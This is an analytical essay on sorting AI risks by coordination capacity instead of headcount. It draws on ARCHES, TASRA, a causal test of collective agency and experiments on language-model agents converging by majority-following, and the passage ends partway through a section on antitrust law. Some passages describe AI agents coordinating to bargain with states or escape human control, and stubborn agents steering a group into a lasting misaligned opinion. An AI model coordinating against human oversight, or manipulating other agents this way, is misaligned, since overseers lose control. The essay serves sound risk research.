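# Coordination capacity versus headcount in classifying AI risk

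## What AI risk taxonomies count, and the argument for counting groups

A taxonomy of AI risk sorts the ways artificial intelligence could cause harm. Researchers and officials use these taxonomies to check that they have overlooked nothing and to match each type of harm with a precaution. Many start from the cause of the harm, such as a criminal or a faulty machine. Multiplicity taxonomies instead sort scenarios by whether one or several humans delegate to one or several AI systems.

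Headcount is the number of separate humans or systems in a scenario, however they relate to each other. It doesn't measure coordination capacity, which is how readily a set of humans or AI systems can share a goal and act on it together. An airline's ten thousand employees and ten thousand strangers holding its tickets have the same headcount, but only the employees can carry out a common plan at short notice. This difference motivates the proposal to classify coordination blocs, which are sets of humans, AI systems or both that act together closely enough for others to treat them as one actor for a given purpose.

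### Accidents, misuse and structure

The best-known division of AI risks, into misuse and accidents, does not explicitly count anything. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, wrote that the field mostly used this division. Misuse is harm that someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause. One of their examples is deepfakes used in a phishing attack. An accident is harm from a system behaving in a way its designers and users did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies aimed at one culprit or one careless engineer.

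They proposed a third, structural perspective, for harm that arises from the incentives and interactions among many actors. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a general war.

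Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the perspectives by asking what would happen if one agent behaved differently. With misuse or an accident, a change in that agent's motives or competence could make the harm much less likely. With a structural problem, the risk would stay roughly the same, and the remedy has to change many people's behaviour at once.

The test depends on what counts as "one agent". Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The brake might well have stayed off if a single engineer had objected, but it would have stayed on if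 the company as a whole had decided otherwise. The crash therefore looks structural if the engineer is the agent, and much less so if the company is. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* says that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries, and this dependence on the choice of agent may be part of the reason.

### The four cells of ARCHES

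Critch and Krueger (2020) explicitly count the people and AI systems involved in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long survey of research that might help to prevent human extinction through AI. They treat the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people want something done and hand responsibility for it to one or more systems. There can be one or several of each, which gives four categories, always named with the humans first.

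- Single/single: a tenant who lives alone asks one AI system to plan the week's meals.
- Single/multi: the same tenant has one system plan the meals, another order the groceries and another pay for them.
- Multi/single: three flatmates share one meal-planning system, and one of them wants no meat.
- Multi/multi: each flatmate has a separate system, and these systems deal with the ordering systems of several shops.

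Critch and Krueger expect powerful systems to leave the single/single cell quickly, because outsiders will want a share of the control, the makers can earn money by selling copies, and rival laboratories will reproduce whatever works. They call this the multiplicity thesis. As a warning about a multi/multi world, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from trading algorithms that competing firms were running at the same time. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, put the loss at over a trillion dollars within minutes, before humans intervened and reversed the damage.

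The four cells in ARCHES mainly organise research. Critch and Krueger separately list the ways a catastrophe might come about, and they first ask whether any single development team was primarily responsible for the dangerous technology. In their example of a case with no such team, one group deploys a harmless system and another releases an algorithm that the system picks up and uses, which makes the system dangerous even though neither group built anything dangerous.

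Other schemes classify risks directly by the number of agents involved. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a dimension named "polarity" with two values, single agent and multi-agent. It describes multi-agent risks as those whose cause nobody can trace to a single agent, so the distinction is not purely numerical. But the label does not distinguish between twelve agents that take orders from one hospital and twelve that belong to strangers.

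### When ARCHES counts many as one

ARCHES counts one person as a single human, and also an institution if it is "sufficiently internally aligned and organized" for an AI system to model it as one human. A ministry with forty thousand staff can therefore fall in the single/single cell. The three flatmates could too, if they settled on a menu and a budget and always gave the meal planner the same instructions, even though there would still be three of them. Critch and Krueger leave open the research question of when and how to treat an institution this way.

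The movement can also go in the other direction. In their account, one way to leave the single/single cell is for the creators of a powerful system to disagree about what to do with it. They may have acted as one stakeholder while building it, so the disagreement changes the cell even though the headcount stays the same.

ARCHES uses a different rule for machines. It counts AI systems as "multiple" if they are operationally separated, which means roughly that each runs on its own physical or virtual hardware, with a high-bandwidth connection among its own sensors, processors and actuators and only low-bandwidth connections to the other units. This rule depends on how much data can flow, whereas the human rule depends on alignment and organisation. Swapping the two rules would give unfamiliar results. The machine rule would split every company into its individual employees, because talking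 and writing are low-bandwidth. The human rule would probably treat a fleet of delivery robots with one objective and one dispatcher as a single system.

Critch and Krueger justify the difference by arguing that somebody has to divide the work among the units and decide how much freedom each should have, and that an analyst who speaks only of "the fleet" loses sight of that problem. They grant that viewing the whole collection as one agent is tempting, and that both views may be useful in some situations. Their argument seems right for an engineer who has to build the fleet, but less obviously right for a city that has to negotiate with the fleet's operator.

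### A precedent in Bostrom's singleton

The idea of defining an actor by its unity, regardless of its size, is older than ARCHES. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would qualify.

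If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count those cultures together with their values as one agency, and hence a singleton. He would say the same of a world that had adopted a single self-enforcing moral code, whose followers favour one another so that holdouts find it in their interest to join. A singleton may contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. He writes that all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems.

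A singleton is more than a coordination bloc because it has to be supreme. Two supermarkets that fix the price of milk might form a bloc for that purpose, but they would still be subject to the police. Bostrom's concept does show that "one actor" can be a usable category even when the actor has billions of members. It also gives a reason not to equate coordination with either safety or danger. A good singleton could prevent an arms race, but a bad one would ruin the whole civilisation and leave no better-run neighbour to learn from.

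### The argument, step by step

The argument for classifying blocs is partly in print and partly a reconstruction. It runs as follows.

1. A taxonomy is useful only so far as it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. Critch and Russell state this, and observe that one could sort risks exhaustively by whether the day of the month is a prime number and learn nothing.
2. Many people can count as one actor if they are aligned and organised enough. Critch and Krueger state this for institutions.
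3. The same people can cease to be one actor although nobody has joined or left. This is also in ARCHES, in the passage on creators who fall out.
4. With the number of AI systems held fixed, the danger varies with how well they coordinate. Critch and Krueger describe trouble at both ends: badly coordinated machines might pollute or use up resources, and unexpectedly well-coordinated ones might bargain collectively with states or powerful corporations.
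5. Coordination capacity is therefore a better guide than headcount to what could go wrong and who could prevent it. This step is reconstructed.
6. The rule that lets an institution count as one should extend to sets of AI systems, and to sets that mix humans with AI systems. This is reconstructed as well, and it departs from the way ARCHES counts machines.
7. So a taxonomy should classify coordination blocs and not individual entities. This is the reconstructed conclusion.

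The argument is weakest at its fifth step. The earlier steps show that coordination matters when the number of agents stays the same. It doesn't follow that the number hardly matters when coordination stays the same, and there is evidence that it does matter. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that the volume of actions and messages a human overseer must follow grows with the number of agents. This is true even if one organisation owns them all. Agents under one dispatcher form a single bloc whether there are ten or ten thousand, but a supervisor could realistically follow only the ten.

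Many similar systems can also fail together without coordinating or sharing a goal. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models. It therefore seems better to read the fifth step modestly, as identifying the blocs first and then recording how many members each has and what those members have in common.

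The sixth step has to address Critch and Krueger's worry about overlooking the parts. The phrase "for a given purpose" in the definition of a bloc mostly does this, because it allows the same group to be counted differently for different purposes. A bank is one actor when a court fines it and several thousand when its security team issues passwords. An AI fleet could likewise be one entry in a list of threats and many entries in an engineering plan.

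Two existing schemes suggest that a classification built on relations would be useful in practice. *TASRA* uses a decision tree that first branches on whether a unified group, "such as a company, military, or social movement", can be identified as primarily accountable for creating the technology. If there is no such group, the harm goes under diffusion of responsibility. If there is one, further branches concern what its members expected and intended. This is already a classification by group, but it considers only the unity of the human creators, regardless of what the AI systems do.

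Reid and colleagues similarly sort deployments of AI agents (systems built on language models that plan, act and observe the result in a loop) into three tiers, by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared set of rules. In open environments, there is no central authority and agents distrust one another by default. The number of agents does not affect the tier, so an IT help desk stays in the same one whether it runs four agents or four hundred. The tiers also pass Critch and Russell's test of usefulness, because different people can intervene in each tier.

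Common governance and coordination capacity are different. Reid and colleagues cite an empirical study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents, and they discuss it under singular governance, where one might expect coordination to be easiest. Conversely, agents with no common governor may cooperate very well. One anonymous respondent quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, was more worried about many interoperating agents whose division of labour and speed put them beyond human control than about the sudden rise of a first human-level AI. This one person's worry is mainly about coordination and only incidentally about number.

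### What coordination capacity consists of

Coordination capacity can usefully be split into four parts: compatible goals, shared information, a communication channel, and a way to hold members to a plan. This list is close to one in ARCHES, where Critch and Krueger call for a mathematical theory of cooperating machines that covers communications and norms as well as the utilities and beliefs already in the standard theory of a single rational agent.

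Units need compatible goals to coordinate, but not identical ones. A buyer and a seller, for example, want different things and can still carry out a sale. Identical goals are also not enough to ensure good coordination. In a standard mathematical model called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, each of $n$ units sees only its own part of the world and picks an action $a_i$ on that basis. The next state of the world depends on all the actions together, and every unit receives the same reward, $R(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $s$ is the current state. The units therefore have the same goal, but they can still do badly because none knows everything the others have seen or what they are about to do.

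Systems can lack shared information even when they serve the same employer and can talk to each other. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain prose. The request omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so the contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong city. When the chatbot has to fill in a form with fixed fields instead, the booking agent finds the empty ones and asks for the missing details.

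Researchers can measure the value of a communication channel. Critch and Krueger describe experiments by Sukhbaatar and colleagues from 2016, in which one central process trained several agents to pursue a common objective. On four tasks, agents with a limited channel did better than agents with none. They also did better than a version with full-bandwidth connections, which suggests that bandwidth alone may be a poor test of whether machines act as a unit.

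Human groups often fail at the last part, keeping members to a plan. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that a collective norm on AI would need a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor compliance, and political means to punish violations credibly. Similarly, Bostrom's self-enforcing code spreads only if monitoring and enforcement are feasible enough.

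Software agents may have another way to make credible commitments, because one program can read another's code. Suppose two players each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Each program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so both cooperate. If one player swaps in a program that defects, the code no longer matches, the other program defects too, and the player gains nothing by the swap. Tennenholtz developed this idea, called "program equilibrium", in 2004. Critch and Krueger stress that agents that can inspect each other can reach some cooperative outcomes that closed agents cannot reach even in principle. Real AI systems are far harder to read than a few lines of code, so cooperation of this kind among them is a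 possibility worth monitoring but has not been proven.

The four parts cannot be added into a single score, because a group that is strong in three may still be helpless if it lacks the fourth, and a strong rule can sometimes make up for weak sympathy.

### Can anyone see it in advance?

Defenders of headcount have a good practical objection. Regulators can count firms in a register, or running copies of a model on a server, before anything has happened. Whether those firms or copies will act together often becomes clear only after they have done so. ARCHES refers to "unexpectedly" well-coordinated systems, which implies that someone had expected otherwise. A taxonomy that assigns its labels after the event is not much use to a regulator.

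The reply is that the count in ARCHES already depends on a judgement about coordination. To put a ministry and its chatbot in the single/single cell, an analyst must first decide that the ministry is aligned and organised enough to be one stakeholder. If two of its departments give the chatbot contradictory orders, the ministry belongs in multi/single, even though its staff is the same. Counting individual people would avoid this judgement, but it would put a two-person bakery and a world war in the same "multi" category.

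This reply rebuts the claim that headcount is the neutral option, but it does not make coordination any easier to observe. Researchers have proposed formal tests of whether many agents act as one, though someone classifying a deployment on a short deadline will usually rely on cruder signs. Some parts of coordination capacity can be checked this way in advance. An analyst can learn from network permissions which agents can exchange messages, and from contracts who can penalise whom. Goals are much harder to observe, especially those of AI systems, so an analyst can often say that a set of agents could act together but can seldom say that it will.

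The tiers of Reid and colleagues have the advantage that an organisation usually knows whose rules its own agents are under, but they warn that people may still put a system in the wrong tier. For example, a company builds a service for human customers and classifies it under singular governance because every agent in it belongs to the company. Then a customer sends an agent to talk to the service in their place, and the system now includes an agent that the company doesn't govern and didn't know about. Classifying the system by headcount would have been no safer, because the company would also have miscounted the agents.

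## Measuring whether many agents act as one

Anyone who sorts risks by coordination bloc needs a way to tell how many actors a set of agents amounts to. A thousand running agents might behave like a thousand actors, ten, or one, and the headcount doesn't indicate which. Statisticians can answer part of the question with a simple formula. Newer work uses simulations, in which researchers change a group's circumstances to see how it responds, or enlarge the group until it stops agreeing.

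### The effective number of independent units

Suppose a shipping company asks $n$ AI agents how long a repair will take and averages their answers. If the agents' errors are unrelated, each extra agent makes the average more reliable. If the errors tend to go the same way, extra agents help less. The correlation $\rho$ measures this tendency. It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always move together. If each agent's error has variance $\sigma^2$ (a measure of spread), and $\rho$ is the average correlation over all pairs of agents, the variance of the averaged answer is

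$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

An average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent agents would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent units:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

For 1,000 agents with $\rho = 0.1$, the denominator is 100.9, so the effective number is about 10, even though a correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice between any two agents. Adding more agents would barely raise it, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$. For a million agents at the same correlation, it would still be just under 10. At $\rho = 0.01$, the effective number for 1,000 agents would be about 91.

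This is a useful correction to headcount when people rely on many agents to catch one another's mistakes. If a hospital has a thousand copies of one model check its prescriptions, it may get far fewer than a thousand independent checks. Sienicki and Sienicki raised this worry about shared models.

But correlation alone does not show joint action. Commuters all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain, without coordinating. AI models can likewise behave alike without interacting. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) estimated which side each of nine language models favoured on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Each simulated population ran on a single model, so different models never exchanged messages. Most pairs of models still tended to lean the same way across topics, and the tendency was stronger within model families.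 The researchers attributed this to overlapping training data and similar training objectives. The formula would give an effective number below nine for these models, even though none of them had influenced another.

Correlation can also mislead in the opposite direction, because agents that divide their work may behave less alike than unrelated agents do. If two night guards take alternate shifts, one is on duty exactly when the other is off, so $\rho = -1$, the denominator is zero, and the effective number is infinite. This is statistically correct, because the number of guards on duty is always one and so has zero variance, but it makes no sense as a count of actors, because the guards are working together under a shared rota.

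An observer could test whether a group is coordinating by interfering with one member and seeing whether the others adjust. If one of two guards calls in sick, the other will probably cover the shift, but commuters will carry on as before when one of them leaves an umbrella at home.

### A causal test

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines a group as a collective agent if a simpler model, with one goal-directed actor in the group's place, correctly predicts how the group responds to interventions. The members need not have a leader or think of themselves as a group. Many philosophers require more, such as shared intentions, which are hard to detect in software.

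The test compares two models.

1. The detailed model contains every member, what each one wants, and how each responds to the others.
2. The simple model replaces the members with one actor that has one goal.
3. A translation links the two. It specifies what a change to the members, such as a tax on some of them, amounts to as a change to the single actor.
4. The researcher makes a change in the detailed model and records how the group ends up behaving.
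5. The researcher makes the translated change in the simple model, works out what the single actor would do, and compares the results.

If the results match for every intervention the translation covers, the group counts as one agent. Few real groups would match perfectly, but the size of the mismatch can measure how far a group is from acting as one agent.

An actor is "goal-directed" here if it chooses whatever best serves its goal in the circumstances. Even a brick could meet this definition, because one can credit it with a goal that every outcome serves equally well, and no observation could refute that. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour changes in at least some circumstances. They prove, under certain conditions on the translation, that members who never adjust to circumstances cannot together form a non-trivial agent. For example,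 a thousand lawn sprinklers on identical timers are perfectly correlated and have an effective number of one, but they water on schedule whatever the weather.

Under this definition, the members of a collective agent do not need to share a goal. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a common type of machine-learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action that the critic rates highest. The critic's goal is accurate prediction and the actor's is a high rating, so neither part aims at the reward itself. Yet modelling the combined system as one agent that maximises reward correctly predicts what it does. Examining the two parts' goals separately would therefore not reveal the goal of the whole.

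A shared goal is not enough to make agents act as one either. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff. Each gets 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single actor controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1, but two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0 because either would lose by switching alone. The one-actor model therefore makes a wrong prediction, and the pair fails the test. The pair passes if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice. The result depends on what the agents expect of each other, even though their number and goal are the same in both cases.

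### One population under three voting rules

Jørgensen and colleagues also used the test to measure degrees of collective agency, in a simulation of 1,000 citizens in five countries. The smallest country had 99 citizens and the largest 412. Each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's satisfaction was

$$U = aq - bq^2 - dQ^2,$$

where $q$ is the pollution of the citizen's own country and $Q$ is the world total. The first term is the benefit of polluting industry, the second makes further pollution less and less worthwhile, and the third is the harm from everybody's pollution together. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $d$ differed from citizen to citizen.

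The researchers then reduced the citizens' preference for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. In the detailed model, all thousand citizens responded to one another until nobody could gain by voting differently. The simple model had only five actors, the countries, each with a satisfaction formula of the same shape. The researchers trained a neural network to do the translation using 1,000 examples and tested it on 500 new ones. Their baseline always predicted the pollution levels from before any intervention.

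They repeated this for three voting rules. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, the rule selects the level with the greatest total benefit to the country's citizens, and payments make honest reporting each citizen's best strategy. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under the random dictator rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides for the country.

| Voting rule | Error with countries as single actors | Baseline error | Change in error |
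|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The citizens and borders were the same in all three cases, so headcount cannot explain the differences. Under the first two rules, an outsider could predict a country's response quite well by treating it as one actor with stable aims. Under the third, the outsider would have done better to assume no change. This is the clearest evidence so far that coordination matters independently of headcount.

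Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting fits the one-actor model by construction, because the sum of the citizens' formulas has the same shape as the country's formula. Its 95.0% result therefore mainly shows that the neural network could learn a translation the researchers already knew existed. The median result is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that a country ruled by its middle voter would behave like a single actor with a formula of that shape.

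The 9.3% for the random dictator is harder to interpret because it has two causes that the comparison can't separate. One is the absence of a stable actor. The country pursues each chosen citizen's aims perfectly consistently, but it has no aim that lasts from one draw to the next. The other is noise, since the draws make pollution levels much harder to predict by any method, as the larger baseline error shows.

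Size did not obviously make a country less unified. Under median voting, the errors for individual countries imply an improvement of about 93% for the country with 412 citizens and about 78% for one with 107. This may be because the median vote of a large group is steadier than that of a small one, and five countries are too few to establish a trend. Jørgensen and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept and say they put simplicity ahead of realism. Their citizens are perfectly rational and have already settled into a stable pattern, whereas groups of real AI agents may still be learning, or may cycle through behaviors without ever settling.

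### The majority force

AI agents might also converge on the same behaviour without a voting rule imposed on them or any instruction to agree. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested this in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), using ten language models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 under a more cautious title, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

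Each group started evenly split between two options with meaningless names, the letters k and z. The researchers picked an agent at random, gave it a list of the other agents' current choices, and asked which option it would support. They repeated this until all the agents agreed or time ran out. The agents had no memory, did not see their own earlier choice, and gained nothing by agreeing. The prompt called the others "friends" but included no instruction to follow them. Many models are biased towards particular labels (strongly towards "yes" over "no", for example), so the researchers swapped the names of the two options at random throughout.

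Groups of 50 agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, with about ten turns per agent, reached full agreement in all 20 simulations. Groups running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Groups running on Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but did not reach it in the time allowed. All the groups had the same headcount, instructions and channel, and differed only in the model.

One curve describes nearly all the models. Let $m$ be the lead of the first option as a share of the group, so that $m = 0.2$ if 30 agents out of 50 support it and 20 do not. The probability that the next agent supports the first option is then approximately

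$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\bigr].$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, makes an S-shaped curve. Its steepness depends on $\beta$, which De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia call the majority force. With $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses between the two options at random. With $\beta = 1$ the next agent picks an option that has 60% of the group about 60% of the time, so a small lead stays roughly the same. With $\beta = 3$ the agent picks it 77% of the time and the lead grows, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the agent picks it 55% of the time and the lead shrinks. The same equation describes a simple model of a magnet, in which many atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only clear exception to the curve, and sometimes went against a small majority.

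A majority force above 1 creates a lasting majority, but full agreement takes more, and how much more depends on the size of the group. Even in a unanimous group, the next agent dissents with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. One round of turns in a group of $N$ agents therefore produces about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters, which is less than one only if

$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N.$$

The researchers derive this threshold more carefully, and it is about 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above the threshold, the time to reach agreement grows slowly with group size. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so in practice a large group never agrees.

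As a group grows, the threshold rises and, for most of the models, the majority force falls. The critical group size is where the two meet, and is roughly the largest group that can be expected to reach a consensus. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. The estimates for large groups rest on few runs, and the researchers timed GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents only once. The models did about equally well on plain counting tasks whatever the length of the list, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that the majority force falls because they miscount long lists.

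In a related simulation, 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B made a series of such choices, and any group that failed to agree split. Some of the resulting smaller groups stayed together, and one with 25 members agreed quickly.

The phrase "beyond human scale" refers to Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many personal relationships one human can maintain, which the researchers put at about 200. But no humans took part in the experiment, and as ScienceAlert pointed out in its report on the study, people hold groups together by means the agents lacked, including language, institutions and shared goals.

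### Headcount comes back in

These findings complicate the argument for classifying blocs, which treats headcount and coordination capacity as separate variables and the second as more informative. In De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's experiment, headcount is one of the causes of coordination capacity. Twenty-five copies of Llama 3 70B can form a bloc when choosing a letter, but 150 copies cannot, even though every copy receives the same prompt. Similarly, firms tend to find collusion harder as more of them join a market.

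Headcount alone would still have been a poor guide, as the groups of 50 show. Classifying the risk requires both the number of agents and the majority force, measured in a group of the size being classified, because seeing twenty agents agree tells a developer little about whether two hundred would.

The ten models date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues repeated the experiment on somewhat newer models, using meaningful opinions instead of letters. They tested the effect of group size on three of these models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500 agents. The majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly as the group grew, so the weakening that limited the older models may be disappearing.

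The size test covered only three pairs of opinions, and the researchers switched the models' step-by-step reasoning off or set it to the minimum, so the results may not carry over to agents that reason before they answer. Group size would still be limited if the majority force $\beta$ stayed constant as the group grew, because the threshold rises with size. With $\beta$ fixed at 3.5, the critical group size would be $e^{7}$, or about 1,100 agents, and at 4.5 it would be about 8,100. Small gains in majority force would therefore allow much larger groups, and in all three model families tested, the larger model usually had the stronger majority force.

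*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports a different effect of size. Agents met in random pairs, and each chose one of two words. Both gained points if the words matched and lost points if they didn't, and each remembered its last five encounters. The models were Qwen's QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, most of them hardly newer than those in the first study. For very large populations, the researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate agents without calling the model each time. They first checked that this shortcut matched direct runs.

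Almost all of these populations reached agreement, even very large ones. The exceptions were large Llama populations on two pairs of words and a few runs with small Qwen populations on a third pair. The winning word was more predictable in larger populations. In a small population, chance early in the run could decide the winner, but above a certain size the same word won whenever the population agreed. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For one pair of words, a single Llama agent preferred the first, but populations of six or more came to favour the second.

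The two experiments differ in how much each agent has to read, which may explain why group size limited agreement in only one of them. In De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's experiment, the prompt lists every other member, so it gets longer as the group grows. In Flint and colleagues' game, each agent bases its choice on five encounters, whether the population has ten members or ten thousand. If this explanation is right, the critical group size depends on both the model and how the agents communicate, and an operator could raise it by changing what each agent sees.

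Both kinds of result are reasons to keep headcount in a taxonomy. Flint and colleagues' agents coordinated at nearly every group size, but the number of agents still affected what they agreed on.

### Agreeing on a letter and carrying out a plan

A thousand agents that all say "k" have agreed without working together. The experiments show this kind of consistency, which is useful for setting a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, but a plan normally requires different members to do different things at the right time. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that "a basic ingredient is in place", but that the study does not show agents able to work together on complex tasks. ScienceAlert's report listed what the experiment left out: dividing up work, understanding what others know, pursuing a common goal, and resisting a majority that is wrong.

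The last of these is more than an omission, because a strong majority force makes it harder. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues extended the curve with a bias $h$, which stands for the model's own preference between the two options:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\bigr\}.$$

If the majority force is strong and the bias is weak, a group can stay for a very long time on the side its members would not have chosen had they started evenly split. This was possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with ChatGPT. The researchers call such a state misaligned, meaning that it goes against the models' own bias, regardless of the opinion's merits.

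An outsider can bring about such a state. In one run, the researchers added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50 ordinary ones. The group adopted the stubborn agents' view and kept it after the researchers removed them. In some cases, stubborn agents equal to less than a tenth of the group were enough. But even 225 made no lasting difference on the question of renewable energy versus fossil fuels, where the bias was strong. Two groups with the same model, size and prompt can therefore hold opposite opinions because of what happened to them earlier. Counting the members or testing one member on its own would not distinguish the two groups.

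Such a group would probably do badly on the causal test even if it were unanimous. A single actor with the members' preference would return to the preferred option once the stubborn agents had gone, but the group does not. One could say that the group acquires a new preference after each such episode, but a model that has to be given a new goal after every event predicts very little. A group could therefore be unanimous without being a collective agent, or the reverse. A thousand agents stuck on an opinion may not form one agent, although the two guards, who are never on duty together, may well do so.

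Large groups doing real work also face problems that don't arise when they only have to choose a letter. *Building MCP-native hierarchical AI scientist ecosystems*, a perspective article on teams of AI agents for scientific research, describes what tends to happen when nobody organises a large team. Agents unknowingly duplicate one another's subtasks, knowledge about the project scatters across private conversations, and the agents' assumptions drift apart. Communication also becomes unmanageable, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of agents, from 300 pairs for 25 agents to 499,500 for 1,000. The article recommends explicit rules for allocating tasks, sharing information and settling conflicts, which is much the same way that human institutions get past Dunbar's number.

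A low critical group size is therefore weak evidence that a set of agents is harmless, because an operator can supply the missing organisation. A high critical group size is also weak evidence that the agents could carry out a plan. Better evidence would come from agents with a job to do, like those that cooperated without being asked in the wiki incident of 2026. Researchers could test this in a laboratory by adapting the method of the voting simulation. They would divide a task among the members of a group, change the rewards or information of a few members, and see whether the others adjust as a single actor with the group's goal would.

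## How competition law decides when several firms count as one

Judges in competition law, called antitrust law in the US, have been deciding for decades how many actors a group of companies counts as. They work from documents and witnesses rather than simulations, and millions of dollars can depend on their answer. Their cases therefore show how a classification by group holds up when people can make money by getting around it.

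### Why the count matters

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy that unreasonably restrains trade. A conspiracy needs at least two actors, so a firm acting alone falls under section 2, which is much milder and applies only when the firm monopolises a market or threatens to. Two bakeries that agree on the price of bread break the law even if twenty other bakeries keep bread cheap. If one company owned both bakeries, it could set a single price for them without breaking section 1.

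The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984) why an agreement between firms differs from an agreement within one. Competition depends on independent centres of decision. When two firms agree to act as one, the market loses one of these centres, and the economic power directed at a single aim suddenly grows. An agreement between two managers of the same firm has no such effect, because they were never pursuing separate interests. The Court had to decide whether this reasoning also applied to an agreement between two companies when one owned the other.

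### Copperweld: two companies with one interest

In 1972, Copperweld bought Regal Tube, a steel tubing maker that had been a division of another company, and made it a separate, wholly owned company. A former head of Regal then founded a competitor, Independence Tube, and ordered a tubing mill from a supplier called Yoder. Copperweld sent Yoder a letter threatening to protect its rights under the sale agreement. Yoder withdrew two days later, and Independence Tube started production nine months later than it otherwise could have.

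A jury decided that Copperweld and its subsidiary Regal had conspired, and awarded damages that came to about $7.5 million after trebling under antitrust law. It also decided that Yoder had not joined the conspiracy, which left a parent company and its subsidiary as the only conspirators. The jurors had used a checklist to judge how separate the two companies were, including whether they had separate managers, clients, offices and bank accounts.

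The Supreme Court reversed the verdict by five votes to three and replaced the checklist with a test of interest and control. A parent and a wholly owned subsidiary have "a complete unity of interest", and the parent can take full control whenever the subsidiary stops acting in its interests. The Court compared them to a team of horses with one driver, and said it did not matter whether the parent kept tight control over the subsidiary.

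Regal's history was good evidence against the checklist, since nothing suggested that Regal had become a greater threat to competition when it changed from a division into a company. The Court also pointed to the distiller Seagram, which turned its subsidiaries into divisions after the Court ruled in 1951 that two of them had conspired with each other. A test based on legal form therefore let a company change how many firms it counted as by filing papers.

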